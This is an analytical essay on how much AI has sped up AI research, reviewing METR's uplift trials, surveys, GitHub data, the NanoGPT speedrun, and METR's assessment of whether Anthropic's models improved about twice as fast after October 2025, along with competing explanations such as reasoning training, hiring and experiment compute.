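The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, since the time horizon of the best models grew roughly fivefold during 2025. It was also uncertain from the start. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if repeated trials varied as much as those in medicine and economics, their results could range from a 55% cut in task time to a 193% increase. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects remains important, because many later estimates rely on people's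 own impressions.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR reported that AI had cut task times by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The cut was 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

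Leaving out even a few such tasks can hide much of the effect. Suppose AI shortens nine 10-hour tasks by 10% each and cuts a tenth task from 20 hours to 2. The ten tasks together take about 25% less time, but a trial without the tenth would show a saving of only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also couldn't reliably measure time for people who ran several AI agents at once. A participant in the first trial reports in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* having held back important or daunting tasks, so that trial may also have missed some of the effect, though on a smaller scale.

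A newer pilot avoids this by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

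The pilot shows that a better AI model made people faster at a piece of AI research. It compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task had a clear numerical goal, so the gain may be smaller in research where success is harder to measure.

### Large gains in code, small gains in releases

Better models have had much less visible effect on ordinary software work. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 of them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The share of their proposed changes that were accepted into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

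The share of changes accepted had little room to rise, because it was already above 90% and developers approved nearly all of their own changes. The number of accepted changes is more informative. Across six model upgrades, developers who switched to the new model got 2.4% more changes accepted per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This interval rules out a large jump in the number of accepted changes, but developers may have used the better models for larger or harder changes.

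Over several generations of tools, the effect on activity is much larger. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete and then two kinds of coding agent are:

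| What they counted | Change after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3× |

AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, fit it into the project and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. If the two have equal weights in the formula from the previous section, output at that stage cannot exceed 1.26 times its old level, however much code AI writes.

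The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not. They could not tell whether this was because the extra apps were poor or because people hadn't found them yet.

These figures are an imperfect guide to AI companies. People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, although the output of developers who adopted AI had not been following a different trend beforehand. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to. Most importantly, a researcher who writes code for an experiment doesn't need to release it, so one of the main bottlenecks on GitHub may matter less in a laboratory. But the data show that a very large rise in code can accompany a small rise in finished work.

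### What AI has added to a research contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public record of results on a task closer to AI research. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Some of their ideas have been used in much larger models.

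In April 2026 METR classified every record in this contest by how original its main idea was. Four records credited an AI system alongside a person, and none of the four contained a deep idea. One AI system noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. Shallow and moderately difficult improvements made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ones added a further factor of only about 1.5. Four records are too few to show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's, especially since recent human contributions looked similar. Nobody has published how many failed attempts came before the AI records or how closely people directed the work.

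METR then ran its own AI agents on the task and compared their costs with those of people. In July 2026, METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. Agents can do better than people on a small budget, but their progress slows sooner. The budget at which people catch up is the agent's "expenditure horizon".

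GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements, but the highest horizon was only about $3,000, even though METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs. At human rates, $3,000 buys an improvement of a little over 1%. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents used their chips wastefully.

METR concluded that agents working alone would not dramatically speed up progress on NanoGPT. AI did worse when it had to invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after using thousands of dollars of computing time. Most researchers choose the direction themselves and delegate parts of the work to AI, which neither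 study tested. Labour uplift can therefore be large even when an agent achieves little on its own.

### What technical workers report

Surveys are cheap to run and can cover a whole job, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

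Speed and value differ because people choose different tasks when they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. For example, suppose that AI cuts a researcher's usual 40-hour week to 30 hours. In the remaining 10 hours, the researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken 100 hours by hand but is worth only as much as 15 hours of the usual work. The gains are then:

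- on the old tasks, 40/30, or 1.3×
- on all the work the researcher now does, (40 + 100)/40, or 3.5×
- in value, (40 + 15)/40, or about 1.4×

Someone who estimates how long this week's work would have taken without AI will get a speedup of 3.5 times, which greatly overstates the gain in useful work.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work for only two of them, and both had clearly overstated the gain. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

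Anthropic's surveys of its staff asked less detailed questions and produced higher figures. According to the forum post *wunan's shortform*, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2× and a mean above 3× in November 2025. By March 2026, the reported uplift was about 4× in a poll of 130 people about Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic did not release to the public.

Anthropic did not make clear what the fourfold figure meant. Redwood Research calculates that if it were a true labour uplift, progress would already be 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt would then expect AI to match people at AI research in about 2.5 years instead of 5. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40×. Greenblatt estimates that doubling progress would take only 5.3×, and another group's model implies 8×. This gap suggests that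 Anthropic's survey was measuring something other than labour uplift.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier survey with fewer than 20 respondents to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In a review published in May, METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

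### Estimating uplift from eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure in July 2026 to estimate labour uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. If coding originally took a share b of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work, the simplest formula is:

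labour uplift = (growth in code)^b

With b at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Code and other work may be easier or harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, but Kwa found that this hardly changes the answer:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speed needed for 8× the code | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
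| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, researchers soon have all the code they need and move to other work. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free most of their coding time. When σ is high, they spend more time coding, so a smaller increase in speed is enough for the same eightfold increase in code. These effects nearly cancel out when code has grown about eightfold, but not at every growth rate.

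The estimate is much more sensitive to its other assumptions:

- *Coding took half of researchers' time.* Kwa chose this figure after asking people what seemed reasonable. If the true share was one third, the uplift is exactly 2.
- *AI helps equally with all code.* If it helps less with code where mistakes are costly, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- *A line of code does as much as before.* In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Together with unequal help, this lowers the uplift to about 1.8–2.1.
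- *The extra code is worth writing.* Researchers now build tools that they would never have written by hand, and Kwa considers it possible that such code is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.
- *People divide their time to maximise research progress.* They may also code more because it has become more fun.
- *AI helps only with coding.* This assumption makes the estimate too low. If AI also makes the remaining work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.2.

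Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and newer models do not seem to write much wordier code. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

The GitHub data are a reason for more caution. Among the developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, code grew 17.3-fold, which would give an uplift of 4.2 by the same formula, but releases rose by only 30%. The study's σ of 0.25 also fits badly with Kwa's model, which would then require coding at Anthropic to be about 270 times as fast. Either Anthropic's researchers have fewer bottlenecks after the coding stage, or much of the extra code adds little. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ between successive stages of software production, so it may not apply directly to an individual researcher's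 time.

Greenblatt's estimates from spring 2026 are lower. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the uplift for engineering alone at 1.6 and the progress speed-up at 1.15–1.2. After the announcement, the Redwood Research essay raised the engineering figure to 1.75 and put the uplift for all research labour at 1.55. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they allow for people doing more of the tasks that suit AI and for AI code that is often less reliable and that nobody fully understands.

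Kwa used code from the second quarter, but that explains only part of the disagreement, because the first quarter's 5.8-fold increase still gives an uplift of 2.4 by the same formula. Low-value code could explain the rest. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function and half the remaining code is worthless, useful code grew only 2.2-fold and the uplift is about 1.5.

An uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 for Anthropic in mid-2026 therefore seems reasonable. By Greenblatt's conversion, this would make progress 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Newer models may have raised the uplift since then.

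### What uplift reveals about the feedback loop

Uplift studies test only whether better AI speeds up AI research, which is the first step of the feedback loop. METR's pilot is the most direct evidence for this step because METR randomly assigned which model people used.

The strength of this step depends on how much uplift rises as models improve. If AI doubled researchers' output and then stopped improving, the effect would fade, as it would after a single round of hiring. One survey or trial measures uplift at only one point in time.

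Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. If effective compute grew 9× in that year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, models gained about 14 points on the ECI, so uplift rose about 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated 9% per point and a feedback gain of roughly 0.6. With METR's figures, their method gives a gain of about 0.2. Some of the increase in uplift came from people learning to use the tools, and excluding that part would lower the estimate further. Both estimates are below the threshold of 1, but they differ threefold depending on whose reports an analyst uses.

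Measuring uplift more accurately would not show how much the faster research improves AI, because that also depends on the returns to research and the supply of chips for experiments. A company's uplift can also come from a competitor's model, in which case the company's own improvements don't make that model more helpful unless they reach the competitor.

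## Whether progress at Anthropic sped up after October 2025

Researchers who work faster don't necessarily produce better models sooner, but METR estimates that Anthropic's models did improve about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the 19 months before. METR bases this estimate partly on a published calculation that outsiders can follow and partly on data that Anthropic has kept secret. The published calculation makes a lasting speed-up likely but leaves its size very uncertain.

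### How to compute a slope ratio

Anthropic introduced the calculation in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The AECI combines Epoch AI's public scores with Anthropic's own, for about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

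Anthropic kept only those of its models that scored higher than all its earlier ones, each at its best-performing setting. It plotted their scores against time, chose a date as the breakpoint, and fitted one straight line before that date and another after it. The slope ratio is:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

A ratio of 2 means that progress doubled in speed only if a point high on the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down, and if the years before the breakpoint are a fair sample of the company's normal pace.

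When few models follow the breakpoint, the ratio depends heavily on where the analyst puts the breakpoint. Suppose scores had been rising 15 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above that line. If the second line starts two months before the new model, the extra 5 points add 30 points a year to the slope, and the ratio is 3. If it starts six months before, they add only 10 points a year, and the ratio is 1.7.

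### The jump in spring 2026

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the slopes from the system card:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

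The ratio of 4.28 deserves little weight. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months before it announced Mythos Preview, so the second line depends almost entirely on one new score. That score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic also found that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method. Epoch AI guards against arbitrary breakpoints in its own study by using a statistical criterion to choose the date and adding a break only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

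Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and compared both models with a trend line through eight earlier ones. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error.

The contrast suggested that model size might explain the bend. Mythos Preview was the first of a new family of models larger than the Opus family, and a larger model can score higher even if research goes no faster. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Anthropic's method leaves out any model that doesn't beat the previous best, so neither Opus model could lower the slope ratio. At the end of May, one unusually large model could still account for most of the bend.

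### What Anthropic reported in August

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

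METR read both versions. Using figures in the private one, it worked out that progress had become 1.97 times as fast by one of the company's leading indicators, and it thought "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2". No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company that reports only whether it is above or below a threshold can leave out the most important information.

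The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

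In its August report, Anthropic also suggested that new tools and new ways of testing the models might have caused a one-time rise in the AECI scores, without any lasting change in the pace of progress.

### METR's eleven weeks of access

METR published its main assessment on 5 November 2026, together with the review. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

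METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured.

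Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could say where information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

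Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. Anthropic's redaction of a table of predicted scores for its upcoming models is particularly unfortunate, because outsiders could have compared the predictions with the real scores a few months later.

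### How large the speed-up was

METR put the breakpoint at 7 October 2025. AECI scores rose about 15 points a year before then and about 29 points a year after, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article on the assessment. The slope ratio is 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If an AECI point were worth as much effective compute as an ECI point, growth in effective compute would have risen from about 10× to about 87× a year. That is close to the change from 9× to 81× that Anthropic's policy uses as its example of doubled progress.

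The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

Such assumptions matter because few benchmarks are hard enough to test the newest models, so the data provide little evidence of how far apart the top scores should be. Suppose each point gained since the breakpoint represents three quarters as much improvement as an earlier one. The 29 points a year would then equal about 22 earlier points, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.45. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any speed-up.

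The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would have made the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less closely than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with their models could be misleading and 1.4 too low.

A slow period before the breakpoint would also inflate the ratio. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year and it had a poor year and a half, the same 29 points would give a ratio of 1.45. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025. In a comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's models showed no sign of the speed-up that reasoning models brought to the industry's frontier in 2024. The baseline therefore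 comes from a period when the frontier had already sped up but Anthropic had not.

The choice of baseline also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. An average that includes a slow period could be well below that rate.

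The bend also appears outside Anthropic's private benchmarks. According to nostalgebraist, the ordinary ECI shows Anthropic's progress roughly doubling in speed in late 2025, although the data are sparse and noisy.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The published figures alone would support an estimate between 1.4 and 2. METR favoured the top of that range partly because of evidence that only it and Anthropic have examined. METR separately guessed that AI's help explained about 80% of the speed-up.

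### A jump or a faster pace

A single jump and a lasting speed-up can look the same at first and then diverge. Suppose the old trend rises 15 points a year. Progress may have sped up to 29 points a year in October 2025, or one model may have jumped 7 points above the old trend in April 2026, with later models gaining 15 points a year as before. The table shows how far above the old trend the best model would be in each case.

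| | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting faster pace | 7 points | 10.5 points | 14 points |
| One-time jump | 7 points | 7 points | 7 points |

The two explanations predict the same score in April but differ by 7 points by October, so most of the evidence comes from the newest models. METR had scores for three of these, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that existed only inside Anthropic. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which let it place released and unreleased models on one timeline.

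Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, compared with 174.5 and 172.5 for the publicly known Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single step at Mythos Preview is still defensible based on public models alone, but that the internal models rule it out. Including the internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

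METR also fitted both explanations to the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models, then used them to predict the scores of four models it had held back (Model 2, Model 3, Opus 5.5 and Model 4). The predictions from a lasting speed-up were off by 1.9 points and those from a one-time jump by 3.9, 新智元 reports. The lasting speed-up did better in 81% of the statistical samples METR drew.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against a jump with no other change, since the jump did better in almost one sample in five. The four models may also provide fewer than four independent tests. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them. Each may share an underlying model with the public model it matches.

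METR compared two simple explanations, but both could be partly right. dprkay replotted METR's published points and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If the second line starts ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, the slope is 1.69 times the old one. With an old pace of 15 points a year, these figures imply future gains of about 25 points a year instead of 29. Counting the jump as part of the new pace would therefore overestimate the following year's gains.

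If the larger Mythos family alone had caused the jump, the Opus models should have stayed on their old trend. They were still on it in April, but in dprkay's plot without Mythos models, the Opus line later rises 34.8 points a year. Anthropic may have trained its newer Opus models on the output of Mythos models, which would let them catch up quickly without a general speed-up. However, dprkay considers this only a partial explanation, because Opus 5.5 came close to the Mythos trend.

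dprkay guesses from these plots that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The plots have too few points, with errors too large, to establish a second change of pace. dprkay admits that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. Trends may also look straight because people keep designing new benchmarks to suit the latest models.

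### When the tests become too easy

Model 4 answered more than half the questions correctly on each of the 15 benchmarks it was tested on. Nine months earlier, Opus 4.6 had scored below half on many benchmarks. When a model gets nearly everything right on a benchmark, the result gives little information about the model, and a few faulty questions have a large effect on the estimate.

Broken questions can make the ECI formula underestimate a model's capability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, capability has to rise by about 13 points for a model's score to go from 20% to 80%. If a tenth of the questions on such a benchmark are broken and a model answers 95% of the others correctly, it scores 85.5%, and the formula puts its capability about 5.5 points too low. METR found three benchmarks on which broken or extremely difficult questions seemed to lower Model 4's scores. Excluding those benchmarks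 raises its ECI score by 1.1 points to 179.7. That is only about two weeks of progress at the new pace, so this problem hardly affects the slope ratio. But fewer benchmarks remain useful each month, so later estimates will be less certain unless Anthropic adds harder ones.

### From graded tasks to open-ended work

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a program or a grader can check whether the answer is right. Research also involves choosing a question and deciding whether a surprising result means anything. Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work of this kind.

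On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on public models' abilities that matter for AI research. The update can't confirm the speed-up at Anthropic, because the assessment of that speed-up depended heavily on models that the public could not use. But it includes the kind of task that the AECI largely misses. Newsroom America reports that models had to design evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people.

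These results measure how good the models are at judgement, so they can't be compared directly with the slope ratio, which describes how quickly models are improving. Models can be worse than people at judging arguments and still be improving twice as fast as their predecessors did. To find out whether judgement has improved faster since October 2025, METR would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models and compare the gains before and after that date.

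Data from other companies suggest that gains on benchmarks may overstate gains in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons that forecasters extrapolated from ECI scores with the length of tasks models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

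A constant gap would not affect an estimate of acceleration, because dividing every time horizon by 33 doesn't change the doubling time. But Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from a different company can't show what happened at Anthropic. But if Anthropic's horizon on real work also grew more slowly than predicted, a doubled pace on the AECI would correspond to a smaller speed-up in the work that its researchers need done.

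## What caused the speed-up at Anthropic

If Anthropic's pace did double, its models gained roughly 14 more AECI points in the year to October 2026 than they would have on the old trend. METR attributes about 80% of the increase, or some 11 points, to AI's help. Critics attribute much of it to a new training method or to extra computing power for experiments, and some Anthropic researchers point to hiring.

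### METR's argument

METR's case for AI has three main premises, and outsiders can check very little of the evidence for them.

| Premise | METR's confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up | Confident | Anthropic's internal compute data |
| Other factors besides AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025 | Probable | Partly public interviews; at least one factor redacted |
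| By October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80% | Substantially uncertain | Partly public interviews; METR's main reasons redacted |

If the first premise is right and training compute grew no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency must have grown faster. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise describes gains in compute efficiency as a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But efficiency can grow faster for several reasons, and METR does not express the same confidence about any of them.

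dprkay finds the first premise hard to square with Mythos Preview, which was much better than Opus 4.7 although Anthropic announced the two models nine days apart. If better algorithms made the difference, Anthropic could have used most of them in both models. One way out is that Mythos Preview's training compute was on the old trend and that of Opus 4.7 was well below it. The premise would then be true, but a comparison of these two models would say little about algorithms.

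Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the third premise. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which an outsider would need to check the 80% figure, which METR calls a guess. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

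AI contributed mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

METR's team does not seem to have believed its conclusion beforehand. Mowshowitz was surprised that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. This is a modest reason to think the redacted evidence was persuasive.

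The second and third premises fit awkwardly with a single straight line after October 2025. Suppose progress ran 14 points a year above the old trend throughout, with other factors supplying 8 of those points at first and 3 a year later. Their contribution would have had to shrink by 5 points just as AI's grew by 5. It is more natural to suppose that the total rose during the year. If other factors always supplied 3 points while AI's contribution grew from 4 to 11, progress would have been about 1.5 times as fast as the old trend at first and nearly twice as fast by the end. dprkay guessed at a similar pattern from the published scores, but those scores are too noisy to confirm it.

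### A training method that reached Anthropic late

The speed-up at Anthropic resembles an earlier one at OpenAI. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Each company's scores follow a fairly straight line before the speed-up and a steeper, fairly straight line after it.

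Each company doubled its pace of improvement once, and Anthropic caught up with OpenAI partly because its original pace was slightly higher. If reasoning training had doubled the industry's pace in 2024 and AI's help had doubled it again in 2025, the leading models would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not improving that fast. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up should need a new explanation. Coding agents were too weak to have caused the 2024 speed-up, and nobody credited them with it.

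This explanation could still be true despite METR's finding about training compute. Developers divide training compute between pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to reason. If Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its models could improve faster while total training compute kept growing at the old rate. METR examined training compute for each domain, but its published report doesn't give separate attributions for each stage of training.

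A year of faster progress at Anthropic isn't evidence against nostalgebraist's view either. OpenAI's faster pace continued well after its change of method, so a change of method could also explain Anthropic's.

The timing fits less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's breakpoint, whereas OpenAI released its first in September 2024, close to the bend in its own trend. nostalgebraist's explanation concerns large-scale reasoning training, so a small early version at Anthropic would not contradict it. But the explanation would then need evidence that Anthropic scaled up the method only in late 2025, and those figures are not public.

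The sizes of both bends are also uncertain. METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so it may be a coincidence that both bends come out near two.

Both sides could be right about different months. The change began in late 2025, according to nostalgebraist, and METR accepts that other factors probably mattered a lot then. They disagree about what kept progress fast a year later. If the gains from reasoning training had begun to run out by then, AI's help may have replaced them. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes up so much training compute that developers may be unable to double its share again. A company in that position can still improve the method or enlarge its training runs, but it can't gain more by shifting compute between stages.

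### How much hiring could explain

By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Staff numbers were already growing before the speed-up, so only faster staff growth could have helped double the pace.

dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5–2× a year. Suppose that growth rose from the bottom of this range to the top. After a year, Anthropic would have a third more researchers than on the old path. If labour has a weight of 0.55 in software research, as Greenblatt assumes, software progress would be 1.33^0.55, or 1.17, times as fast. Training compute and software contribute equally to progress in the normal year that Anthropic's policy describes, so total progress would be about 9% faster.

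A doubling is far beyond this. Software progress would have to triple, and with everything else unchanged, that would take about 7.4 times as many researchers as on the old path. METR reviewed Anthropic's staff numbers and is very unlikely to have missed such an increase.

Headcount may understate what new people add. A few exceptional researchers can change a company's direction, and someone who brings a working method from a competitor could save months. Hiring could therefore account for much of the 20% that METR leaves to other causes, and perhaps more of the early speed-up. But hiring is unlikely to explain most of a doubling unless the new staff were much better than the old.

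### More computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have given its researchers more of it as AI made them more productive. The argument uses Greenblatt's formula:

pace of software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

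Suppose AI multiplies research labour by four. If experiment compute stays fixed, four times as much labour shares the same chips, and an extra chip is worth 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as much as before. If the price of chips hasn't changed, the company should keep adding them until the ratio of compute to labour returns to its old level. It then has four times the experiment compute, and software progress is four times as fast.

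On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the essay, this attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The other 20% is still attributed to METR's unnamed causes. AI's contribution drops from about 11 AECI points to about 6.

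Some interviews with Anthropic's staff support the idea. One researcher described trying ten ideas to see which worked, and another said that ideas and compute, not code, now limited their research. If people are running many more experiments, they must have obtained the chips to run them.

But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. The table shows how the result changes if Anthropic made only part of the ideal increase in compute. For a fourfold uplift, the ideal increase in experiment compute is also fourfold, so half of it on a logarithmic scale is a doubling.

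| Part of the ideal increase that Anthropic made | AI's share of the whole speed-up | Experiment compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% |
| 30% | 64% | 16% |
| 50% | 57% | 23% |
| All | 44% | 36% |

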